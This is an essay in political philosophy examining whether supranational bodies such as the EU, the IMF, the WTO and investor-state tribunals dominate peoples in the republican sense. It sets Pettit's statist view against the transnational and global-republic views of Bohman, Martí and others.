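# Republican non-domination and contestability as standards for supranational authority

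## Domination, arbitrary power and legitimacy

Republicanism, as most political philosophers now use the word, is a theory of freedom and government. Its central claim is that people are free to the extent that nobody holds uncontrolled power over them. Someone subject to such power is unfree even if its holder never uses it. The basic idea is Roman. Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and the American revolutionaries took it up, and in recent decades the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have revived it in a form often called neo-republicanism.

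Most of this work concerns citizens and their own state, but supranational authorities now hold considerable power too. These are bodies above the state whose decisions bind states or individuals, or are hard for them to refuse. The European Union makes law that binds people in its member countries, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions to its loans. Voters have little direct control over most of these bodies, so republicans have asked whether contestation might supply some of the control that elections supply at home. Contestation means challenging decisions through procedures or public action that can force decision-makers to reconsider. To understand why it might work, one needs the theory that republicans first developed for masters, employers and states.

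### The kind master

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the master has a legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. On the view of freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin made standard, a person is free so far as nobody interferes with their choices. The kind master's slaves therefore have a fair amount of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave even becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this hard to believe. The slave has improved his situation by getting better at handling his master, but he still has a master. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that he hated slavery itself and not merely its incidents.

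On the republican account, the slave lacks freedom as non-domination, which is secure protection against anyone's power to interfere at will. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches this idea by extending an argument of Berlin's. Hobbes had counted people unfree only when something blocks the option they actually want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so freedom must require that all the doors be open, including those a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the open doors at his own discretion, so that whoever walks through does so because the doorkeeper lets them. If a prisoner cannot become free by adjusting his wants, it is hard to see why anyone should become free by charming a doorkeeper. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a critical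 paper, quotes Pettit as saying that nobody gets free by "cozying up to the powerful".

The same reasoning applies to whole peoples, and the American colonists were among those who used it most effectively. In 1766 the British Parliament gave way to their complaints and repealed the Stamp Act, but at the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, names the Declaratory Act as one of the things that particularly enraged the colonists. Joseph Priestley complained that a power to make them pay one penny was also a power to make them pay their last.

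### What counts as domination

Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices open to the other. Critics such as Markoc, in *A Critique of the Republican Conception of Freedom* (2011), use much the same definition.

Interference must be intentional, so bad weather does not count, and it must affect a person's options. An agent interferes by removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit reasons that an offer the recipient can refuse is not interference, because it leaves the existing options in place and adds a new one. He allows that an offer nobody can refuse reduces freedom in the same way as a penalty. A loan to a government with no other lender is hard to classify as either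 kind of offer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, neo-republicans usually hold that only agents can dominate, because only agents can interfere. Agents in this sense include states, companies and other organised bodies. In a separate debate about structural domination, some theorists locate it in rules and social positions.

Domination requires only the capacity to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the case of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty, even if the worker does not know about the employer's power. If people learn years later that someone could have interfered with them at will, they discover that they were less free than they thought. The holder of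 the power, however, must be aware of having the means to interfere, since an agent who does not know it can interfere cannot do so at will.

The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble. In Pettit's definition, a power of interference is arbitrary when nothing suitable checks it. An experienced slave can predict his master very well, and a kind master still dominates, so arbitrary power need not be random, unjust or ill-intentioned. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do bad things and does not belong in the definition. By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), he had largely switched to "uncontrolled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a clearer word for the same view, while granting that some passages of the 1997 book could mislead.

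Republicans disagree about what must control power to keep it from being arbitrary. On the procedural reading, associated with Frank Lovett, power is not arbitrary if effective, commonly known rules reliably constrain it. On Pettit's democratic reading, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Inside a working democracy, power that meets one standard will often meet the other. This is less likely above the state, where an agency might follow its published rules exactly although the people affected had no hand in writing them. Such an agency still has arbitrary power on the democratic reading, which makes supranational bodies look more troubling than the procedural reading does.

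Pettit's second example, in contrast to the kind master, shows interference without domination. Andrea wants to drink less, so she gives Bob the key to her whisky cabinet and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. That evening she asks for the key and Bob refuses. He has interfered with her choice, but he does not dominate her, because he acted on her instructions and has to answer to her for it. Simpson stresses that this depends on Andrea's control. If Bob kept the key because she irritated him, or even because he had decided for himself that it was good for her, he would dominate her, even though the cabinet and the delay could be the same.

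Every government interferes with people constantly, through taxes, prohibitions and penalties. If freedom meant the absence of interference, every law would reduce it, and the only question would be whether the loss was worth it. Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination, so a law need not make anyone less free in this sense, provided the people subject to it control the power that made it.

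### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

The third part of the definition is limited to "certain choices" because nobody could be protected in every choice they might want to make. Protecting one person's freedom to push others around would leave those others dominated. Republicans therefore concentrate on the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everybody can exercise at the same time. These usually include thought and speech, association and religion, occupation and residence, and some rights of ownership and exchange. The details vary with technology and culture, and law has to settle them.

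Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference. The test concerns whether they have such a reason, not how they feel or behave, since a timid person may flinch before a neighbour who has no power over them and a defiant slave may stare down his master. It does not demand total insulation. Trivial penalties matter little, and social norms or the prospect of being shunned can sometimes restrain the rich as well as a statute would. Some people will need material support as well as legal protection, because without it others could exploit their need. The test is a rough index and leaves a great deal to local judgement.

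### Private domination, public domination and legitimacy

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, points out that people could have laws that protect workers from employers and wives from husbands, and could look each other in the eye, even under a benevolent colonial government, local elite or despot. They would have escaped private domination, the kind that other people and organisations in their society impose. They would still suffer public domination, because only the ruler's goodwill would keep those laws in place.

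Social justice concerns the relations that a government's laws set up among the people it governs, while legitimacy concerns the government's own power over those people and what makes it acceptable for the government to rule them. Pettit allows that a legitimate state may have a social order that is not fully just, and that an illegitimate one, such as a despotism with excellent laws, may have a social order that is broadly just.

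Pettit denies that good results or good rulers confer legitimacy. He says that people living under a benevolent dictator are slaves of a sort, though lucky ones. He gives more attention to the claim, which he finds in Daniel Bell's defence of Chinese political meritocracy, that rulers of proven ability and virtue might be legitimate. A virtuous ruler is more reliable than one who governs kindly to be remembered well in history. But virtue can lapse, and power tends to erode it, so the subjects still depend on the ruler continuing to govern well.

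This argument relies on a premise that Pettit states more than he defends, that benefits cannot make up for subjection to another's will. Somebody might agree that the despot dominates and still think a desperate country right to accept him. Part of the reply is that legitimacy, for Pettit, gives people who object to the laws a duty to contest them within the system instead of overthrowing it, though not a duty to obey every law. The subjects of a good despot may have prudent reasons to keep quiet, since revolutions are bloody, but it is hard to see why they would owe him that restraint. Because this duty rules out overthrowing the system, it also gives a legitimate state a reason to provide ways of contesting its laws.

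If neither benefits nor virtue is enough, the remaining possibility is that the people subject to a state keep its will from being alien to them. They cannot realistically do this through unanimous consent to every law, and staying in a country is weak evidence of consent when every other territory also belongs to a state, which may refuse entry. Rousseau proposed putting the state under a single general will, but this leaves the outvoted under a will they do not share. Pettit sets the less demanding condition that individuals share equally in controlling the state, even if they do not each agree with what it does.

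### Three powers of the state

In the 2026 paper, Pettit structures this idea of control around three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens, each of which needs its own constraint.

The first is corralling power, the power to force people to live under a particular state or to keep them there against their will. Pettit argues that history has made it unavoidable that everyone lives under some state, and that this is not evidence of any particular state's power. A state does exercise corralling power when it stops its citizens from leaving. The remedy is a constitutional guarantee of the right to leave, which the citizens themselves uphold.

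A state that let everyone leave could still have discriminatory power, which is the power to treat individuals in like cases differently as it pleases. The rule of law guards against this by requiring laws to be general, fairly stable, and possible to know and follow, and by requiring different agencies to interpret them consistently. Pettit doubts that such rules will hold unless the constitution also divides power among bodies that check each other, including, at a minimum, independent courts.

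Discretionary power is harder to deal with, because even an impartial state might impose whatever uniform laws it pleased, regardless of what its citizens thought. Two kinds of procedure help limit this power. Citizens can select who governs through elections and scrutiny of appointments, and individuals or groups can use the courts, the media or street protest to contest what the government does. Republicans also call these authorial and editorial control. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms the paper answers, doubts that a people could be strong enough to check the state without dominating its own members.

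Pettit uses the tough-luck test to distinguish losing a political decision, as somebody always does, from being dominated. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near someone's home. That person is angry and may have good arguments against the site. The test is whether they also have reason to attribute the decision to a hostile or indifferent will, or can put it down to bad luck under a system that they and everyone else share in controlling. The system passes if its proper working would have produced the same decision, even if an official did bear the neighbourhood a grudge. It can pass even when the loser believes it failed, and the loser remains free to keep fighting the decision.

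A state cannot pass this test by majority voting alone. In the 2016 paper, Pettit notes that where there are fixed ethnic or religious minorities, a state that only follows the majority imposes an alien will on them. A group that loses every time has some reason to suspect that its losses are not just bad luck. His remedy is a set of common standards, such as equality and free speech, that emerge from long public argument and that citizens force officials to respect whoever wins. The test is still hard to apply, because it depends on what a properly working system would have done, and in a close case the winners and losers are likely to disagree about that.

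### Power above the state

A power-holder need not be a state, or have a state's reach, to dominate people. Pettit gives the example of lifesavers on a beach. Their job is narrow, but if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers. A specialised international agency can be in much the same position. Its remit may be small, but within it the people or governments who need the agency's approval may have no control over the agency.

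A supranational body that makes rules for individuals directly raises much the same question of public domination as a state does. If it deals only with governments, any domination of individuals is indirect. Pettit lists the World Bank, the IMF and the World Trade Organization, along with stronger states and multinational companies, among the agents that could hold arbitrary power over a people that governs itself well at home. A stronger state might invade or impose sanctions; an agency might threaten to withhold recognition or help unless the government adopts the policy it favours. Pettit thinks the domination of a state matters for the sake of its citizens, not the state itself, because their control over their government is worth less when it has to do what an outsider wants. The outside power reaches them through their own laws, and they can vote out the ministers who passed those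 laws without affecting the body that required them.

Pettit makes an exception for constraints that a state endorses, as it may when it signs a treaty. In this case, the treaty corresponds to the whisky cabinet and the state to Andrea. The comparison holds only if the state could have refused to sign and its citizens had some control over it when it signed.

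## The case for free states and limited international agencies

Republicans who want to control supranational power without building a world democracy usually start with states. They propose that citizens control their own governments and that these governments jointly control whatever international bodies they need, which gives citizens indirect control over those bodies. Philosophers call this position statist. The word can mislead, because most of the position's defenders think that existing states and agencies fall far short of what it requires.

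In *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010), Pettit asks what could make an international agency legitimate towards the states it regulates, in the way that democratic control helps make a state legitimate towards its citizens.

### The membership problem

Citizens should control their state, but it is less clear who should control an international body. Pettit calls this the membership problem, and none of the obvious candidates is a good answer to it.

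Republicans care about states only for the sake of the people in them, which is a reason to give every individual in the world control over international agencies. But these agencies deal mostly with governments, and mostly governments are able to argue with them, withhold money or refuse to cooperate. People whose government answers to its citizens can already act through it, but people living under a dictatorship cannot, and calling them members of a global public would not give them any means of control. Giving control to all existing states, roughly as the UN General Assembly does, would let a dictator speak for the people he dominates, who would gain no influence over the agency themselves. If only legitimate states had control, an agency could answer fully to its members and still do as it liked to everyone who lived elsewhere.

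Pettit responds by giving a legitimate international order two tasks. Among peoples whose states answer to them, it should prevent domination and stay under their joint control. For people whose states are oppressive, or too weak to protect them, it has a duty to do what it can to help them acquire states that answer to them. Until then, these people have no share in controlling the order.

In the 2016 paper, Pettit attaches conditions to this help. Aid should get a failing state working again and not leave it dependent. Several states should give it together, because a lone benefactor could become a master. Outsiders should intervene against oppression only on the basis of established standards, such as widely recognised human rights, and not in the name of an ideal that others dispute. A state might therefore fail the republican test of legitimacy without anyone else being entitled to invade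 it.

Someone must decide which states count as legitimate. Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising Sovereignty"?*, a study of Pettit's theory in light of international law, finds Pettit's line between representative and unrepresentative states unclear, especially because Pettit admits that no country's politics has come close to republican ideals. The line matters because only representative states have a claim against foreign domination. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, challenges that restriction, and the challenge has some merit. If a foreign power controls a dictator's trade policy, his subjects lose no control they previously had, but they gain a second master who would remain if they overthrew him.

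### Association, exit and shared reasons

Legitimate states could exercise joint control through a world federation with power to coerce them, or through a voluntary association that they join by agreement and may leave. Pettit prefers the association because its members can still refuse its demands. A federation would have power over its member states as a state does over its citizens, so it would need a comparable degree of popular control.

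Pettit also thinks a world federation very unlikely. He reasons that if one state gave up its power alone, another would take over its territory, and he sees little chance of all states giving up power together. He allows that a world state, or a world without states, might satisfy the republican ideal better. His case for states therefore depends partly on a prediction, and it would need a further argument to persuade anyone who thought a world federation feasible.

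Other republicans offer reasons to keep political authority with states. According to Smith in *A normative foundation for statism*, a sovereign state has direct political authority over people, unlike bodies that work through governments. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, gives the more common argument that free institutions need power close enough for citizens to reach, decisions simple enough for them to follow, and a public that keeps watch. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to non-domination and too little to the old republican belief that free institutions depend on virtuous and patriotic citizens. That belief would be a reason to stay with states even if a larger body promised to dominate people less. But it is unclear how strongly it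 counts against larger bodies, since India and the United States have patriotic citizens and are vastly larger than the city republics where the belief developed.

A formal right to leave an agency at any time may give a state little control over it, even though the right seems to put the state in the position of Andrea, who could always change her instructions about the whisky. A country that left the World Trade Organization would lose guaranteed terms of access to most of the world's markets, and a country that left the IMF during a debt crisis might find no other lender. Staying under those conditions is poor evidence that the member controls the agency, just as staying in a country is poor evidence of consent to its laws.

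Thomas Christiano, a theorist of democracy, also favours a voluntary association but looks more closely at how states join it. Martí, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, describes Christiano's model, a fair association of democratic states, as a very qualified statism. In this model, authority originates in the claims of individuals in a deeply interdependent world and passes to international organisations through the consent of those individuals' states. Christiano wants that consent to come from fair negotiation. Many people complained that rich countries used hard bargaining against poor ones in the talks that led to the WTO, and on his account such bargaining counts against the organisation's legitimacy even though every member signed.

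Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, objects that Christiano does not fully appreciate how international legitimacy should constrain national democracies. Climate change illustrates the worry, since a perfectly democratic government may refuse a treaty that people elsewhere badly need. If its consent is essential, its voters have a veto over those people's prospects. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), by contrast, agrees with Christiano that being affected by decisions abroad does not entitle people to global democracy. Its reason is that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens can treat one another justly only under a common legal order, so the answer could change. The essay also allows international institutions some legitimacy for the good they do, even without democracy or fair agreement,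 which Pettit's approach would not.

Since exit is a weak safeguard, Pettit relies on the reasons governments must give each other while they remain members. To get others to accept a rule, a government must go beyond its own interests and offer reasons they can recognise as relevant, for instance that the rule treats like cases alike or benefits everyone. Over many rounds of argument, some of these reasons become common ground. Members can then hold an agency to policies and procedures that fit these shared reasons, and a government that loses a particular decision can regard it as tough luck.

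Pettit's "global public reasons" are standards for international organisations, the counterpart of the common standards that citizens impose on their own state. He warns that an organisation that does not keep to them may dominate its members. But they restrain an agency only if governments can object when it departs from them and it has something to lose by ignoring the objection.

### The imbalance problem

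A sufficiently strong state may have very little to lose by ignoring shared reasons. This is Pettit's imbalance problem, and it affects the agencies too, since such a state can also pressure the officials who are supposed to apply those reasons. Five states have a veto in the Security Council, but even in bodies with equal votes, some members can risk more than others. When the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation stood to lose its largest funder. A small country that left would mostly harm itself. The right of exit therefore protects weak members poorly and gives strong ones another means of pressure.

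Pettit proposes that states conduct more of their dealings through international agencies and forums, where even a strong state has to argue in terms that others accept, and that weaker states band together. The 2016 paper argues that weak states should not rely on international bodies alone, because stronger states may have undue influence over them. Pettit also puts some faith in reputation. Most governments, including oppressive ones, claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples. If they plainly act otherwise, other states will think less of them, and they will lose some influence.

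It is doubtful how much reputation can do to protect weak states. Thomas cites, among other cases, *Nicaragua v United States*, in which the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States had walked out of the proceedings, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It may have lost some esteem, but Nicaragua could not rely on that for protection. Combining with other weak states looks more promising because it changes what a strong state can get away with. However, a strong state can tempt members away one at a time, and a bloc that can stand up to outsiders may be able to push its smaller members around.

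### Sovereign liberties and straight talk

Protecting a people from domination cannot mean protecting everything its government might want to do. For Pettit, a free person is secure in the basic liberties, which everyone can exercise at once, and a free people is likewise secure in what he calls the sovereign liberties, the choices that every people can exercise at once.

These liberties are much narrower than the sovereignty European princes acquired after the treaties of Westphalia in 1648, which let them do more or less as they wished within their borders. A people has no sovereign liberty to interfere with other peoples by military, economic or diplomatic means, except perhaps in retaliation. It also may not strip shared fishing stocks, or add unilaterally to climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Its state may not oppress the people themselves. An international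 order has to define and protect the remaining choices, and Pettit expects that they can be defined only through long debate and compromise.

Some cases will be hard to settle this way. A government that sets a low rate of corporation tax is making a decision about its own budget, which seems central to sovereignty, but it may also be taking revenue from its neighbours. States have to decide together whether this is a sovereign liberty, and strong states will have more say in the decision. Pettit's scheme therefore needs a fairly balanced order to define the liberties that are supposed to keep the order balanced.

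Pettit suggests a straight-talk test for judging whether a people has enough protection. Representatives of different countries and agencies should be able to deal with each other frankly, with none forced to talk like a supplicant or entitled to talk like a master. They may still bargain and withhold information, but no obstacle that could be remedied over the long run should prevent them from dealing squarely. Pettit concedes that the test is less vivid than the eyeball test for individuals. It needs the same care, since a skilled diplomat from a dependent country may sound confident. The clearest case of failing the test is probably a finance minister asking the only available lender for an emergency loan.

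The minister's discomfort matters because the people she represents control their government only within the limits the lender sets. Pettit therefore concludes that being free from domination by one's own state and belonging to a people free from outside domination are two aspects of one ideal.

This gives republicans a reason to object to foreign domination without treating nations as sacred. It also limits the objection, because defending a government's independence would do little for citizens who had already lost control of it.

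### Stronger institutions for the sake of states

Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni accept nearly all of this but propose a more demanding programme. Their article *What is a Free State?* (2016) argues that people can be free only in a free state, and that globalisation has made free states hard to sustain. *Free states for free citizens!?* groups them with Pettit as republican internationalists, who defend states as the only context in which citizens can be free.

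Ronzoni has since restated their position with the example of supply chains. Workers in a poor country may endure terrible conditions because a multinational company can press their government to keep labour standards low or overlook violations. The same company can threaten to leave a country with better standards unless it weakens them. Often the company does not need to threaten, because governments that know it could leave adjust their laws in advance, as a slave adjusts his behaviour to his master's moods. Both countries still hold elections, but their governments put more effort into looking responsible to investors than into representing voters.

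Tax competition can work in the same way, and no single government can do much about it. Ronzoni draws on the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that democracy, national independence and fully globalised markets cannot all coexist. Rodrik would keep the first two and restrain the third through a new version of the Bretton Woods settlement, which governed international finance after the Second World War. States would agree on rules, possibly including capital controls, that left each room to make its own economic choices. This would partly involve undoing existing integration, and it would require international institutions strong enough to bind states that gain from the present arrangement.

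Ronzoni calls the result a demoicracy, a term from writing on the European Union for several peoples who govern together without becoming one people. The institutions must protect every state's capacity to govern itself without taking over the powers they protect. She admits that this balance is very delicate and that the arrangement asks a lot of citizens, who would have to keep their main political loyalty at home while joining foreigners in a large programme of reform. She hopes they would do it partly out of self-interest, as workers on strike support each other because they share a problem. She points to nineteenth-century republicans who helped each other against Europe's old monarchies.

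Pettit disagrees with Laborde and Ronzoni less than it may seem. His goals for states include restraining companies that play one government off against another, and he describes their view as congenial. They differ mostly in how much they think a state needs from international agencies to be free. If ordinary market pressure can undermine a democracy, then limiting agencies to a few modest tasks leaves much of the domination in place. But if agencies are given more power to reduce it, states then have to control that power. *Taking back control* makes a different criticism, that egalitarians who look to international control have not grasped the full range of threats that arise where domestic and international politics meet.

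### Investment tribunals

Both versions assume that states can control the agencies they create. Pettit regards other states as the main danger to a free people, and agencies as easier to control, because states set them up and run them jointly. Thomas tests this assumption mainly against international economic law, where it does not hold up well.

The most awkward examples come from investor-state arbitration. Under many treaties, a foreign company that thinks a government has wrongly damaged its investment can bring a claim before a panel of arbitrators appointed for the case. Local companies have no such right. Many of these cases go to a centre attached to the World Bank, whose rules let a losing state seek annulment on limited grounds but give it no ordinary appeal. The centre cannot publish a full award unless both sides agree, though it must publish extracts of the reasoning. The International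 Court of Justice could not make the United States comply, but a winning investor can ask courts in many countries to enforce an award. In 2014 tribunals ordered Russia to pay over 50 billion dollars to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, under an energy treaty that Russia had signed but never ratified.

A tribunal can affect policy without deciding a case. Canada banned imports of a petrol additive in 1997, and its American manufacturer, Ethyl, brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 1998, shortly after the tribunal agreed to hear the case, Canada lifted the ban and paid the company about 13 million dollars. The claim was probably not the only reason, since the government had also just lost a challenge to the ban under a domestic trade agreement. Still, Thomas is right to treat such cases as a problem for Pettit, because the possibility of an enormous award gives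 a government reason to drop a policy its voters want, even if it would have won.

A defender of Pettit can point out that states agreed to all this, but some of that consent was weak. Thomas mentions week-long events in the early 2000s at which a UN agency brought officials from many poor countries together to negotiate investment treaties in bulk, and research suggesting that governments often signed without understanding their obligations. States also cannot leave quickly. The treaty in the Yukos case protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws, so a newly elected government that withdrew could still be bound by it several terms later.

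A better reply is that Pettit's standard already condemns such arrangements. He names international agencies among the bodies that can dominate a people, and a tribunal that keeps part of its reasoning private and hears no ordinary appeal is a poor example of discipline by shared reasons. On this reply, Thomas has shown that Pettit was too optimistic about agencies, but not that free peoples are the wrong ideal. That seems correct, but it makes the programme less modest, because states would have to renegotiate many treaties together, against the wishes of some strong members.

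It is also unclear what should replace the tribunals. Investors can argue that they need protection from the host government's arbitrary power. Thomas answers that an investor's home state could take up the claim. Home states used to do this, sometimes by force. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over unpaid debts and other claims. For a weak country, a flawed tribunal may be less dominating than a strong state acting for its own companies.

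A dispute over water in Bolivia raises a different difficulty. In 2000, after residents of Cochabamba protested against steep price rises, the government ended its contract with the water company Aguas del Tunari. The company's owners had moved part of its ownership to the Netherlands, and in 2005 a tribunal accepted that the company could sue under a Dutch treaty with Bolivia. The tribunal had already refused local groups' requests to take part in the case. The company dropped its claim in 2006 for a token payment, after campaigners in several countries had supported the residents. The residents had a state to represent them, but its government had signed both the contract and the treaty.

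## The case for institutions that answer to individuals across borders

The tribunal in the Bolivian water case heard from a company and a government but refused to hear from the people who paid for the water. Some republicans conclude from cases like this that having a free state is not enough, and that individuals also need supranational institutions they can influence without going through a government. These transnational republicans largely share Pettit's idea of domination, but disagree with him about who suffers it across borders and how much authority above the state is needed to prevent it.

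### Power that bypasses the state

On Pettit's account, people whose state was representative, effective and free from outside control would have little to fear from abroad. Martí (2010), in *A Global Republic to Prevent Global Domination*, thinks this may have been true when peoples lived in relative isolation but no longer is.

*Resisting the Global Leviathan* (Linger 2017) gives the example of a state that closes its borders to all Muslims, or to everyone with blue eyes. The policy puts no pressure on any particular government, and the people it controls live all over the world. Each could be a citizen of an excellent republic and still be subject to the policy. A statist could reply that their governments can protest for them, but a government may not want to use much of its influence on behalf of the few citizens who want to travel.

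Martí's longer list includes foreigners living in a country where they have no political rights, people whose livelihoods depend on a distant company, and people affected by Mexico's handling of swine flu in 2009 or by the safety of Russian nuclear reactors. The foreign resident is probably the clearest case, because the host government can change the terms of her stay and she has no vote. Swine flu is a weaker case, because Mexico did not mean to infect anyone and carelessness is not interference in Pettit's sense. Martí grants that such cases often have no particular dominating agent, and says that the people affected lack legal protection against what others may do. They plainly have an interest in how another country manages an outbreak, but showing that the country dominates them requires a further argument.

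James Bohman, whose *Democracy across Borders* (2007) is a leading statement of the transnational view, worries instead about the power that democracies delegate. As he explains in *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), they have handed many decisions to bodies that are supposed to act as their agents, such as the World Trade Organization. Whoever appoints an agent normally decides what the agent is for, but Bohman thinks officials in these bodies exercise authority with very little accountability to citizens, even indirectly. A government that answers to its voters in every other respect can still expose them to such officials by delegating power to them.

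### The power to begin

Bohman uses the term "democratic minimum" for the least that citizens need, which is the ability to initiate deliberation. Citizens have this ability when they can put a new question or claim before those who decide and have them deal with it. He takes the idea from Hannah Arendt, who identified political freedom with the capacity to begin something. A slave whose kind master asks for her opinion still lacks this freedom, because she can only respond to what he starts.

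This standard requires more than consultation or a right to object. Suppose a development bank publishes its plans for dams and must answer every objection. Villagers might get the bank to move or cancel a dam. But if they would rather have wells, and the bank has no procedure for them to propose any, they have editorial control but no power to initiate. Contestation may therefore be a poor substitute for elections, since many rights of challenge only let people react to a decision that someone else has framed.

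Bohman therefore considers Pettit's standard too weak. In 1997 Pettit required power to track people's interests, and Bohman objects that a power could do this while the people under it had no way to make claims of their own. The objection is fair to the 1997 formula but less so to Pettit's later view, which requires citizens to share in controlling the state. They still disagree about the world beyond the state, where Pettit would have peoples raise new questions through their governments and Bohman wants individuals to be able to raise them too.

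The democratic minimum is a threshold well short of full justice. Bohman uses it to address a circular problem, which is that democracy is supposed to make societies more just but seems to need a fairly just society to work. People who can at least initiate deliberation can begin this process by demanding the rights and resources they still lack, and changes to the procedures themselves. Bohman adds that extreme poverty can take away the ability to initiate deliberation as effectively as tyranny.

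He hopes that global institutions will give people standing simply as human beings, and mentions the International Criminal Court as a forum where individuals can make claims against those who violate their rights. The court falls short of his standard. Victims can send information to the prosecutor and take part in proceedings, but only the prosecutor, a member state or the Security Council can start them.

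### Why many peoples and not one

Bohman rejects the idea of giving everyone the power to begin by making them citizens of one world democracy, because a democratic majority in one unit can dominate the people of another. He uses the example of American cities, which US law treats much like corporations, with only the powers that larger units allow them. Suburbs can decide how to fund their schools from local property taxes without considering the effect on the city next door. City residents can vote at several levels, but the larger unit can still overrule them and the neighbouring suburbs can ignore their interests.

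Joining the city and its suburbs in one region would help with the schools, but the region would have neighbours of its own, and the same argument would support a still larger unit. Bohman sees no principled place to stop. He asks how different peoples, or demoi, should relate to each other instead of which one ought to be sovereign. Each demos should have what the political scientist Robert Dahl called a quasi-open agenda. Since people belong to several units at once, they could use their membership of one to put questions on the agenda of another.

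A Carnegie Council review of the book describes the result as a large, differentiated federation. Power stays at the lowest possible level unless moving it up gives citizens more control. Bohman finds precedents in Diderot, Richard Price and other eighteenth-century critics of empire. They feared that governments ruling colonies by force would weaken the checks on their power at home, and saw a federation that dispersed power as the alternative.

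The reviewer finds it puzzling that Bohman stops short of full political integration, given how much he expects of a common human community. Dispersing authority also creates a practical difficulty when institutions disagree. Suppose a health agency wants to ban a pesticide and a trade agency regards the ban as an unlawful barrier. If neither has the last word, they may argue for years, or the side with stronger backers may get its way. Martí expects dispersed institutions to compete for some problems and to avoid others by insisting that someone else is responsible.

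### A global republic

Martí would give these disputes to a common final authority. His global republic is a highly decentralised federation with separated powers and tighter constitutional limits than a national government has. States would keep their sovereignty over a wide range of issues but could not refuse the federation's decisions on the rest. He deliberately leaves the details open, but considers several proposals compatible with the idea, including a second UN chamber that represents people instead of governments, a world constitution that applies directly to individuals, and courts to enforce it.

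Martí mainly argues that voluntary cooperation fails where it matters most. Every country may want emissions to fall but prefer that others make the cuts, and an organisation that needs its members' consent cannot compel those that refuse. A small island can likewise insist on its sovereign right to be a tax haven. States could respond by giving agencies enough power to act quickly without asking permission each time, but Martí thinks this would create the institutions of a global republic, even if states didn't call them that.

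Two other writers reach a similar conclusion from Pettit's own premises. In 1997 Pettit discussed protecting the weak either by making them as strong as anyone who might dominate them or by setting up an authority that protects everyone. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that making all nations equally powerful is neither feasible nor acceptable, so republicans must work towards a global state. Linger points out that Pettit rejected balancing strength against strength among individuals, because he thought it would lead to a war of all against all, but later advised weak states to band together against strong ones. Pettit also argues that people who dominate others do not stop doing so by resolving not to interfere with them, since they could change their minds. Linger thinks this is also true of states that promise to respect an order which only they enforce.

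This is a good argument against relying on promises, but it does less to support a world authority, because somebody has to restrain that authority too. Inside a state, Pettit ultimately relies on citizens to resist a government that breaks the constitution, since no higher government can do so. A global republic would depend on its citizens in the same way. The weak would still need some strength of their own, and might have to use it against the authority that was supposed to protect them.

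### The fear of world despotism

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against a single world power in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, to one power that had absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that such a power would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. But he was describing a universal monarchy. In the same essay he accepts a world republic as correct in theory, though he says states will not accept it in practice, so both supporters and opponents of supranational authority can cite him.

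Pettit objects that no member could leave a world federation. Martí answers that people already cannot really opt out of living under a state, and that a republic is legitimate because it is the most effective protection against domination, whether or not anyone can leave. His answer seems to base legitimacy on results, which Pettit rejects, although Martí would also put his republic under democratic control. It also leaves out the value of having somewhere to flee. Edward Gibbon wrote that when the Roman Empire fell into the hands of one man, the world became a prison for his enemies. Someone who escapes a bad government today can at least ask another for protection, but opponents of a corrupted global republic would have no other government to ask.

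Martí would meet the general danger of concentrated power by dividing it, as republicans have always proposed for states. He complains that those who fear a world sovereign seldom explain why dividing power would not work. Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, gives a fuller reason to think it could. He reconstructs a republican tradition of thought about security from classical antiquity to the founding of the United States. In this tradition, people are in danger both under anarchy, where no authority restrains violence, and under hierarchy, where a ruler restrains everyone else without being restrained. Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for the remedy, an order in which the parties restrain each other.

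As technology has extended the reach of weapons, anarchy has become dangerous over greater distances, so the area that needs such an order has grown. Deudney thinks that in the nuclear age this area is the whole world. He concludes that security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint, and that political liberty will not survive without new kinds of global union.

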